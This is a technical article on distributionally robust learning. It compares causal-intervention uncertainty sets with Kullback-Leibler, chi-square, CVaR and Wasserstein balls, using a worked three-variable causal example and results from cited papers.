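# Choosing uncertainty sets in distributionally robust learning: causal interventions or divergence balls

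## Worst-case learning and the set of distributions it guards against

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for fitting predictive models that may be used on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the training data. A distributionally robust method considers a set of possible test distributions and picks the predictor whose largest expected error on any distribution in the set is smallest. The idea comes from operations research. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Two families of sets are common in machine learning. Balls contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, and intervention sets contain the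 distributions that changes to a causal model would produce.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Write $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the target and $\ell$ for a loss function such as squared error. Given $n$ training examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

The case for ERM rests on the law of large numbers. If test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, the average training loss approximates the expected test loss, so a predictor that does well in training should also do well on the test examples. This argument no longer applies when the test distribution is different. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with a classifier of cows and camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts,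 so a rule that uses only the colour of the landscape has a low training error but misclassifies cows on a sandy beach. ERM can choose this rule while working as designed, because the landscape does predict the animal in most of the training photographs.

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a year, or an experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments that supplied the training data from the usually much larger collection in which the predictor has to work. That collection might be every country in the world when the training data come from ten, and it includes future periods when the data are economic records divided by time. Researchers commonly pool and shuffle their data, which erases the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out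 that this record is what lets us tell which correlations are stable.

Distributionally robust learning replaces the average by a maximum. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the uncertainty set, the set of test distributions under consideration (much of the literature calls it the ambiguity set). The objective is

$$\min_h \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X), Y)].$$

The inner supremum is the robust risk of $h$. In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as a game in which one player picks the predictor and an opponent who has seen it picks the worst distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. The loss is averaged over that distribution, so one extreme data point does not determine the result. Kuhn and colleagues contrast this with robust optimisation, an older approach that guards against the worst individual outcome and can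 therefore be overly conservative.

The robust risk is guaranteed to be an upper bound on a solution's expected test loss if the real test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, but not otherwise. The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ therefore reflects everything we know or guess about future data, and different choices yield different predictors from the same training distribution. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes two extremes for linear prediction with squared loss. A set that contains only the training distribution gives ordinary least squares, which is ERM for this loss, while a set that contains every intervention on the features gives the coefficients of the causal model.

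Under squared loss, every predictor has infinite robust risk if the uncertainty set contains every distribution, because some distribution puts $Y$ arbitrarily far from the prediction. The objective then cannot rank predictors, so the set has to be restricted. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) begins from the same point, that generalisation is impossible unless something restricts how the test distribution may differ from the training distribution.

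When the uncertainty set is too large, the minimisation gives up accuracy on likely distributions to reduce the loss on distributions that never occur. Singh and colleagues warn that the resulting predictor can have a higher risk on the data it is actually used on. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, describe the problem geometrically. If test environments differ from the training environment mainly in one direction, a ball wide enough to reach the farthest of them extends equally far, by its own measure of distance, in every other direction, so the predictor has to allow for shifts there too. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) argues that distance-based sets are also large in bandit problems, where a learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, and that they lead to policies that are too cautious.

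### Shifts, mechanisms and interventions

The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ factors into the distribution of $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, and either factor can shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of $X$ changes while that of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. Singh and colleagues mention diabetic patients, whose ages may differ between a large city hospital and a small rural one. If age is the only feature and the outcome at each age is the same in both places, this is covariate shift. The distribution of $Y$ given $X$ can also change. In the cow example, a green background may be strong evidence of a cow in one country and weaker evidence in another, so the same picture calls for a different prediction.

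Causal models explain where such changes come from. A structural causal model (SCM) is a list of equations, one for each variable,

$$X_j = g_j(\text{direct causes of } X_j,\; N_j),$$

in which the $N_j$ are noise terms, independent of one another in the basic version. Its causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The equation for a variable, or equivalently the conditional distribution of that variable given its direct causes, is its mechanism. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others alone. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, so a class of interventions produces a set of distributions, and that set can serve as $\mathcal{U}$.

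Christiansen and colleagues treat the SCM as a technical device. It has to reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions under interventions, but its other causal implications, such as the ordering of the variables, may be wrong.

The running example is about as small as an SCM can be while still separating causes of the target from effects:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

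with independent standard normal noises. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ by a linear rule without intercept, $aX_1 + bX_2$, under squared loss. One may think of $Y$ as a disease, $X_1$ as a risk factor and $X_2$ as a laboratory reading that the disease affects. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same model with an adjustable variance $\sigma^2$ for the noises of $X_1$ and $Y$, and the version here sets $\sigma^2 = 1$.

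Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature, and the equation for $X_2$ can show all of them.

- Fixing a value: $X_2 = 0$. The variable no longer depends on its causes, and the arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$ disappears. The usual names are do-intervention and hard intervention. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives the complete knockout of a gene as a laboratory case.
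- Replacing a mechanism: $X_2 = -Y + N_2$. The direct cause is the same but the equation is new. When the set of direct causes stays the same, the term is soft intervention, and gene silencing is the corresponding laboratory case.
- Adding a shift: $X_2 = Y + N_2 + d$. The old equation stays and gains a constant or random term. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) classes this shift intervention as a type of soft intervention, and *SCOUT* (2026), a method for discovering causal graphs, describes it equivalently as a change in the mean of the noise.

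### Two predictors for the running example

Under a shift of size $d$ in $X_2$, substituting the equations into the prediction error gives

$$Y - aX_1 - bX_2 = (1-a-b)N_1 + (1-b)N_Y - bN_2 - bd.$$

The noises are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the expected squared loss is

$$L_d(a,b) = (1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2 + b^2d^2.$$

The training distribution has $d = 0$. Setting $a = 1-b$ removes the first term, and the remainder, $(1-b)^2 + b^2$, is smallest at $b = 0.5$. The least-squares predictor is therefore $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, with loss 0.5, and ERM converges to it as the training sample grows. It gives weight to $X_2$ because $X_2$ contains information about $N_Y$, the part of the target that $X_1$ cannot explain.

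The causal predictor applies the target's own mechanism, using only the target's direct causes. Here it predicts $Y$ by $X_1$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The error is $N_Y$, and the loss is 1, twice that of least squares on the training distribution. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the causal coefficients can never have a smaller training loss than least squares, which minimises that loss, and that the gap may be large.

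Interventions on the features alter the comparison. The losses below follow from the same substitution.

| Intervention | New equation | Loss of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Loss of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift in $X_1$ | $X_1 = N_1 + 2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed value of $X_2$ | $X_2 = 0$ | 1.25 | 1 |
| Shift in $X_2$ | $X_2 = Y + N_2 + 2$ | 1.5 | 1 |
| New mechanism for $X_2$ | $X_2 = -Y + N_2$ | 3.5 | 1 |

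The shift in $X_1$ is a covariate shift. The best prediction of $Y$ from both features is still $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, and least squares keeps its advantage. A shift in $X_2$ is also an intervention on a feature, but it changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. After a shift of size $d$, the best prediction is $0.5X_1 + 0.5(X_2 - d)$, because every patient's reading is now $d$ higher and subtracting $d$ recovers the original reading. So intervening only on features does not guarantee covariate shift, since the result depends on whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the target.

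Arjovsky and colleagues vary $\sigma^2$ to show that the weight on $X_2$ is unstable. In their version, least squares gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weight on $X_2$ is about 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$, compared with 0.5 here. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every case.

When $X_2$ shifts by $d$, least squares has loss $0.5 + 0.25d^2$ and the causal predictor has loss 1, so the two are equal at $d = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Someone who is confident that the shift will never exceed 1 should prefer least squares, whose loss is then at most 0.75. If the shift turns out to be 4, that loss rises to 4.5. The causal predictor protects against shifts of any size, but its loss is twice that of least squares when there is no shift. Which predictor is better depends on the range of $d$ to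 plan for, and the training data cannot be used to determine that range because they all come from $d = 0$.

The test case from here on is $d = 2$. Least squares then has loss 1.5 and the causal predictor has loss 1.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Early distributionally robust methods defined the uncertainty set by moments, as Scarf did with the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share the same moments. Kuhn and colleagues report that this led researchers in the 2010s to define the set as a ball, which contains every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution, typically the empirical distribution of the data. Two ways of measuring that distance dominate, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still presents them as the canonical examples.

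An $f$-divergence compares how often the same outcome occurs under two distributions. Let $P_0$ be the training distribution and $w(z) = dP/dP_0(z)$ the ratio of the two densities at the outcome $z$, so that $w(z) = 3$ means that $z$ is three times as frequent under $P$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

$$D_f(P \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(w(Z))].$$

Setting $f(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(s) = (s-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Both are zero when $P = P_0$ and infinite when $P$ gives probability to outcomes that are impossible under $P_0$. A ball of either kind therefore contains only reweighted versions of the training distribution. Neither divergence is symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters.

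The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues ask the reader to picture two piles of sand. A transport plan says how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns the first pile into the second. In symbols, for $p \ge 1$,

$$W_p(P, P_0) = \Big(\inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\|Z - Z_0\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

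where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions of $Z$ and $Z_0$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z_0$ has distribution $P_0$. Since sand can move to places that were empty, a Wasserstein ball may contain outcomes that the training distribution rules out.

In the running example, a shift of size $d$ in $X_2$ has KL divergence $d^2/2$ from the training distribution, chi-square divergence $e^{d^2} - 1$ and, with Euclidean distance on $(X_1, Y, X_2)$, Wasserstein distance $|d|$. For the test case the values are 2, about 53.6, and 2. At $d = 4$ they are 8, about 8.9 million, and 4, so a radius is meaningless unless the distance is specified. Two shifts at the same distance can also affect the loss differently. Shifting $X_1$ by 2 leaves the least-squares loss at 0.5, while shifting $X_2$ by 2 triples it, although both shifts have a KL divergence of 2 from the training distribution.

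## Divergence and Wasserstein balls around the training distribution

For an $f$-divergence, the ball of radius $\rho$ is the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal{U}_f(\rho) = \{P : D_f(P \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho\},$$

and for the Wasserstein distance and a radius $r$ it is

$$\mathcal{U}_W(r) = \{P : W_p(P, P_0) \le r\}.$$

Neither definition refers to a causal graph, to environments, or to the variable that will shift. The robust risk over such a set is a supremum over infinitely many distributions, so it cannot be computed by checking each one. Duality turns it into a minimisation over one or two real numbers, and the resulting formulas also show which predictors have low robust risk under each ball.

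### Reweighting the training distribution

Divergence balls arise naturally in statistics as confidence regions for a vector of estimated probabilities. *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013) considers decisions in inventory control and finance that depend on such a vector. It shows that a linear optimisation problem remains tractable over the ball for most of the divergences in common use, and extends the result to problems that are nonlinear in the decision variables.

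In machine learning the ball surrounds the whole training distribution. In terms of the density ratio $w$, the expected loss under a member $P$ of the ball is $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w\,\ell]$, where $\ell$ is short for $\ell(h(X),Y)$. The robust risk is therefore

$$R_\rho(h) = \sup_{w \ge 0} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w\,\ell] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w] = 1,\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(w)] \le \rho \big\}.$$

The opponent in this game hands out weights. They must average to 1, so that the result is a probability distribution, and they must stay within the divergence budget. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the first constraint and $\lambda \ge 0$ to the budget. The opponent's problem then splits into a separate problem for each outcome, which is to choose the weight $w$ that maximises $w(\ell - \eta) - \lambda f(w)$. The maximum is $\lambda f^*((\ell-\eta)/\lambda)$, where $f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{st - f(t)\}$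 is the convex conjugate of $f$. Averaging over outcomes and restoring the constant terms gives

$$R_\rho(h) = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \eta} \Big\{ \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\rho + \eta \Big\}.$$

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) takes this dual from Ben-Tal and colleagues and from earlier work by Alexander Shapiro. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, the expression is jointly convex in $\eta$, $\lambda$ and those parameters, so a single convex minimisation can fit the predictor and find its worst case at the same time.

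The training distribution enters the formula only through averages of a function of the loss. Two predictors whose losses have the same distribution under $P_0$ therefore have the same robust risk, even if one makes its errors on rural patients and the other on urban ones. The robust risk also doesn't depend on whether a large loss comes from an unstable feature or from noise that no feature could explain.

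Since the opponent can only reweight, no distribution in the ball contains a cow on a beach unless some training photograph shows one. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls for leaving out too many relevant distributions. The restriction is even tighter in a finite sample, because a ball around the empirical distribution of $n$ examples contains only reweighted versions of those examples. A continuous test distribution therefore lies outside it at every radius. Duchi and Namkoong therefore treat the worst case over the sample as an estimate of the worst case over the ball around $P_0$, which is the ball that has to contain the test distribution.

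### Kullback-Leibler, chi-square and the worst subpopulation

For the KL divergence, $f^*(s) = e^s - 1$. The minimisation over $\eta$ has an explicit solution, which leaves one parameter:

$$R_\rho(h) = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \big\{ \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}] + \lambda\rho \big\}.$$

In a KL ball, the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss, in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. The robust risk is infinite unless $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is finite for some $\lambda$, so a KL ball cannot be used when the loss has heavy tails.

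For the chi-square divergence, Duchi and Namkoong minimise over $\lambda$ instead. With the definition $f(s) = (s-1)^2$, which is twice theirs, their result reads

$$R_\rho(h) = \inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \sqrt{1+\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\big]^{1/2} + \eta \Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count, so robustness to reweighting amounts to control of the upper tail of the loss. When the radius is small, the best threshold lies below every loss that occurs and the positive part changes nothing. The minimisation then gives

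$$R_\rho(h) = \text{mean of } \ell + \sqrt{\rho} \times \text{standard deviation of } \ell.$$

The corresponding weights are $1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,(\ell - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, and the formula holds as long as none of them is negative. The square of a normal error with mean zero has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times its mean, so the formula holds up to $\rho = 2$. At a radius of $\rho = 0.5$, the worst-case loss is twice the training loss.

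Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, puts a cap on the weights in place of an average penalty. For a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the set contains every $P$ with $w \le 1/\alpha$. These are exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. The robust risk,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(\ell - \eta)_+] \Big\},$$

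is the average loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. For a continuous loss this subpopulation consists of the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the largest losses. With a squared normal error and $\alpha = 0.1$, it has about 4.4 times the average loss. Duchi and Namkoong note that every $f$-divergence ball is equivalent to a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of $\alpha$. They also report that it is hard to say which subpopulation size corresponds to a given radius, so CVaR is the easiest of these sets to explain to someone who has to choose its size.

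### The running example in a Kullback-Leibler ball

The smallest KL ball that contains the shift of 2 in $X_2$ has radius $\rho = 2$. Any predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ with training loss $m$ has error $e = Y - aX_1 - bX_2$. This error is a sum of independent normal noises, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance $m$.

The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{e^2/\lambda}$. Multiplying the normal density by them yields another normal density with mean 0 and a larger variance, say $vm$. Since the weights depend on the error alone, the conditional distribution of everything else given the error stays the same, and the KL divergence between the two joint distributions equals that between the two distributions of the error:

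$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - 1 - \ln v) = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v - \ln v = 5, \quad v \approx 6.94.$$

The equation for $v$ does not contain $a$ or $b$, so the robust risk of every linear predictor is 6.94 times its training loss. Least squares, $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, therefore minimizes both, with a robust risk of 3.47. The causal predictor has a robust risk of 6.94.

At the actual shift, least squares has loss 1.5 and the causal predictor has loss 1. The bound of 3.47 is correct but loose, and worst-case loss over the ball ranks the two predictors in the wrong order. This happens because the opponent uses the entire budget to add noise to $Y$, which raises the loss of least squares more than a shift in the laboratory reading would. The least-squares error is independent of both features in this model, so the reweighting leaves the distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$ unchanged and raises the variance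 of $Y$ around its prediction from 0.5 to 3.47. No predictor can reduce the loss from this added noise.

Adjusting the radius changes $v$ but not the predictor. Changing the divergence does not help either. The smallest chi-square ball that contains the shift has radius 53.6, and solving its one-parameter dual numerically gives a factor of about 7.9 instead of 6.94. No CVaR ball contains the shift, because the density ratio of two normal distributions with different means is unbounded and so exceeds every cap $1/\alpha$.

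Duchi and Namkoong prove the general fact behind these results. If one predictor's loss is stochastically smallest, meaning that it is the least likely to exceed any given threshold, then that predictor minimises the robust risk over every $f$-divergence ball. Least squares has this property when the features and the target are jointly normal with mean zero, and also when a linear model with symmetric, single-peaked noise is correct. A divergence ball can therefore improve on ERM only when no predictor's loss is stochastically smallest.

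### When the ball returns the ERM classifier

The same effect occurs in classification, even without assuming normality. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the error rate determines its whole distribution, and the robust risk depends only on the error rate. With a chi-square ball of radius 1, the mean-plus-deviation formula gives a classifier with a 10 per cent error rate a worst-case rate of 40 per cent, and one with a 20 per cent error rate a worst-case rate of 60 per cent, so their order is unchanged.

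Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for $f$-divergence balls in general. As long as a classifier's worst-case error rate is below 1, it beats another classifier in the worst case exactly when it beats it on the training distribution. Minimising the worst-case error rate therefore gives the same solutions as minimising the ordinary one. At larger radii the worst-case rate reaches 1, first for the poorer classifiers and eventually for every classifier that makes errors, and it no longer distinguishes between the classifiers that have reached 1.

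Classifiers are usually trained on a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss, because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gradient methods make no progress on it. With a surrogate, the conclusion needs more conditions. Hu and colleagues assume unlimited data, a predictor that can be any measurable function, a differentiable $f$, and a surrogate that treats the classes symmetrically and yields the best possible classifier under ordinary risk minimisation. Under these assumptions, which they acknowledge are strong, the worst-case problem again has a solution that predicts the most probable label under the training distribution.

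Their other result applies to finite samples and restricted models, including neural networks, provided the output is a single number, as in binary classification. Every stationary point of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that grows faster where the original loss is already large, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. In classification, the steeper loss is another surrogate for the same error rate, and it makes training more sensitive to outliers. In regression, the training loss is usually also the one that matters at test time, so a steeper loss can provide real robustness to reweighting, although it still increases sensitivity to outliers.

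A ball returns exactly the ERM classifier for the 0-1 loss and in the idealised limit. With a surrogate loss and a limited model, the two classifiers can differ. Hu and colleagues measured the difference on eight data sets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. The classifier from the ball had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight. They also computed the worst error rate over changes in class proportions. By that measure, the ball did better than ERM on two data sets, the same on one and worse on five. On satellite image data, its worst-case error was 47.9 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for ERM.

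They trace the problem to the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately. To fix this, they let users sort the examples into groups and give all members of a group the same weight. On a data set of census records, ERM and the unrestricted ball both had a worst-case error over class proportions of 30.4 per cent. Grouping lowered this to 19.1 per cent but raised the ordinary error from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. The method works only if users can say in advance which groups will grow or shrink.

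### Moving probability mass

In a Wasserstein ball the opponent changes the examples themselves and pays for the distance. With order $p = 2$ the cost of moving an outcome from $z_0$ to $z$ is $\|z - z_0\|^2$, and the average cost may not exceed $r^2$. The dual has a single parameter:

$$\sup_{W_2(P,P_0) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma r^2 + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_z \big\{\ell(z) - \gamma \|z - Z_0\|^2\big\}\Big] \Big\}.$$

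For a fixed multiplier $\gamma$, the opponent moves each example separately to the point that maximizes the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. A smaller $\gamma$ corresponds to a larger ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states the result for any starting distribution and for continuous losses and costs, so it holds for both the sample and the population.

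The inner supremum closely resembles adversarial training, a method for protecting neural networks against small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst one within a fixed distance and trains the network on the results. A Wasserstein ball of finite order $p$ limits only the average $p$-th power of the distance moved, so some examples can move a long way while others stay where they are. When $p = \infty$, every example has the same maximum distance, and the two methods coincide under mild conditions.

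Sinha and colleagues turn the dual into a training procedure by fixing the penalty weight $\gamma$, which means they no longer set the radius directly. For each training example $z_0$, the algorithm uses gradient ascent to search for the point $z$ that maximises $\ell(z) - \gamma\|z - z_0\|^2$, then updates the network with the gradient of the loss at that point. The search is easy when the loss is smooth in $z$ and $\gamma$ exceeds a bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes, because the quadratic penalty then outweighs any upward curvature of the loss and the objective has a single peak. For networks with the common ReLU activation, whose loss has kinks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, so they recommend smooth activations.

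Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, all the methods compared classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The new method was the most robust to attacks with small perturbations, but did worse than other forms of adversarial training against large ones. Its guarantees are also limited to small perturbations, because a low penalty on perturbations removes the single peak, and the algorithm is then no longer guaranteed to find the worst case.

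### Linear regression and the norm of the coefficients

For linear prediction with squared loss, the dual has a closed form. Suppose only the features may move, so changing $Y$ has infinite transport cost, and distance is measured by the Euclidean norm. Let $\beta$ be the coefficient vector and $e$ the prediction error on an example.

Moving the features by a vector of length $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|\beta\|$, and the opponent chooses the direction that enlarges the error. The inner problem is thus to maximise $(|e| + t\|\beta\|)^2 - \gamma t^2$ over $t$. For $\gamma > \|\beta\|^2$ the maximum is

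$$e^2\, \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - \|\beta\|^2},$$

and for any lower price it is infinite. Let $m$ again be the training loss, the average of $e^2$. Minimising $\gamma r^2 + m\gamma/(\gamma - \|\beta\|^2)$ over $\gamma$ gives $\gamma = \|\beta\|^2 + \sqrt{m}\,\|\beta\|/r$, and substituting this value back leaves a perfect square:

$$\sqrt{\text{worst-case loss}} = \sqrt{m} + r\,\|\beta\|.$$

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, showed in this way that minimising the worst-case loss over the ball is the same as minimising the square root of the training loss plus a penalty on the coefficients. The radius acts as the regularisation parameter, and the penalty uses the dual of the norm in the transport cost. When distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and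 the method is the square-root Lasso, an established tool for regression with many features. Blanchet and colleagues obtain similar identities for logistic regression and support vector machines from a ball of order 1, where the robust risk is the average training loss plus the radius times the norm of the coefficients.

The order $p$ of a Wasserstein ball matters for squared loss. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) derives the robust risk for every order from 2 to infinity and shows that it is infinite below 2. Moving a small mass over a large distance $t$ increases the $p$-th power of the Wasserstein distance in proportion to $t^p$, but increases the squared loss in proportion to $t^2$. For $p < 2$, moving a tiny mass far enough can therefore make the risk arbitrarily large without leaving the ball.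 For orders of 2 and above, the robust risk has the form of an adversarial training risk in which the permitted perturbation can vary from example to example. At order 2 the adversary moves each example in proportion to the size of its error, and at order infinity it moves all examples by the same distance.

Fitting a square-root Lasso thus already solves a distributionally robust problem. The penalty that results from the ball depends on the size of the coefficients and treats stable and unstable features the same way.

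### The running example in a Wasserstein ball

The shift of 2 in $X_2$ has Wasserstein distance 2, also when only the features may move. With $r = 2$ the predictor has to minimise

$$\sqrt{(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2} \;+\; 2\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

At $a = b = 0$ the prediction is always 0, so the loss is the variance of $Y$, which is 2, and the value is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A small step away from zero lowers the first term by at most $\sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58$ per unit of length and raises the second by 2 per unit, so it cannot lower the function. Because the function is convex, no larger step lowers it either, and the minimiser is the zero predictor. Its robust risk and its loss under the actual shift are both 2.

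Stefansson and colleagues give the general threshold. At order 2, the zero predictor is optimal if and only if the radius is at least $\|\mathbb{E}[XY]\| / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}$, where $X$ is the feature vector. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y] = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y] = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 2$, so the threshold is again 1.58. Adversarial training, the case of infinite order, has a threshold of about 1.98 on the same data, so it also yields the zero predictor when each example may move by 2.

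| Predictor | Training loss | Robust risk, KL ball | Robust risk, Wasserstein ball | Loss at the shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | 0.5 | 3.47 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 6.94 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 13.87 | 2 | 2 |

The causal predictor has the smallest loss under the shift but the largest robust risk over the Wasserstein ball. The penalty grows with the length of the coefficient vector, which is 1 for the causal predictor and 0.71 for least squares. The transport cost does not take into account that the shift will leave $X_1$ unchanged.

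For least squares, the worst-case distribution subtracts twice the error from both features of each patient. If $Y$ lies 1 above the prediction, both features drop by 2, the prediction also drops by 2, and the error becomes 3. Every error triples in this way, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5. Someone would have to know each patient's error to adjust the features like this. A laboratory whose readings are all 2 too high adds the same amount to each reading regardless of the patient's error, and the resulting loss is a third of the worst-case loss.

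A smaller ball no longer contains the shift, but its minimiser has a lower loss there. At $r = 1$ the minimiser is about $0.21X_1 + 0.35X_2$, with loss 0.74 in training and 1.23 at the shift. It improves on least squares at the shift because its coefficients are generally smaller. $X_2$, the feature that moves, still gets more weight than $X_1$ because it has the stronger association with $Y$ in the training data. The loss at the shift is at least about 1.22 at every radius, so no Wasserstein ball of this form matches the causal predictor's loss of 1.

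The result depends on which variables may move. If the target can also move, at the same transport cost as a feature, Blanchet and colleagues show that the norm of $(-\beta, 1)$ replaces the norm of $\beta$. The penalty is then flat near $\beta = 0$, so the optimal predictor always uses the features to some extent. For $r = 2$ the solution is about $0.25X_1 + 0.39X_2$, with loss 1.27 at the shift. One can also let only $X_2$ move, but that choice requires the kind of knowledge that a plain ball doesn't need.

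### What balls offer without a causal graph

A ball is blunt, but it requires little from the user. The data can be a single pooled sample with no record of which environment each point came from, and the user supplies only a distance and a radius. The radius is hard to choose, but it is one number, whereas a causal model requires a claim about every arrow in the graph. Duchi and Namkoong remark that a divergence ball can be described in causal terms, as a family of interventions on a hidden variable that influences both $X$ and $Y$, but they consider this correspondence nearly a tautology and do not specify what form the interventions take.

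The computations scale to large problems. For divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong alternate between finding the worst-case weights by a fast bisection and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss. They use this method on data sets of up to roughly 100,000 examples. They regard Wasserstein balls as harder because exact reformulations exist only for restricted classes of losses. Linear regression has such a reformulation, and the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues handles smooth neural networks at moderate levels of robustness.

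Both kinds of ball also have finite-sample guarantees. With a chi-square ball of fixed radius, the robust risk of the fitted predictor approaches the best attainable value at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate in statistics. The rate is slower for divergences that penalise large weights less, because the worst-case distribution can then concentrate on rarer outcomes, about which a sample contains less information. If $f(w)$ grows like $w^{1.5}$, for example, the rate is about $n^{-1/3}$. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. For Wasserstein balls around the true distribution, Sinha and colleagues bound the worst-case loss by a quantity computable from the training data, plus a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. They caution that the bound may be too large for applications where security is critical.

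Stefansson and colleagues bound the error in recovering the true regression coefficients when the distribution has not shifted, using a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Under a sparsity condition, the squared prediction error falls like $1/n$, and the right radius does not depend on the unknown noise level. These results are a good reason to use such a ball as a regulariser, but they are not evidence that it protects against a shift of fixed size, which requires a radius that does not shrink.

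The strongest argument for divergence balls is that they protect minorities nobody has identified. If the tenth of a population with the highest losses has an average loss of 3, then every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population has an average loss of at most 3, even if nobody recorded the attribute that defines it. A method that relies on group labels can guarantee this only for the groups it has labels for.

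Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the consequences with mixtures. In the simplest case, the task is to choose one number close to observations from two groups, with nine tenths of the observations scattered around 0 and one tenth around 1. Under squared loss, ERM gives the average, 0.1. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the number that minimises CVaR approaches the midpoint, 0.5, which is also the best choice for someone who knows the groups and wants to limit the loss of the worse-off one. Minimising CVaR requires no group labels, and the same convergence holds in linear regression when each group has its own coefficients.

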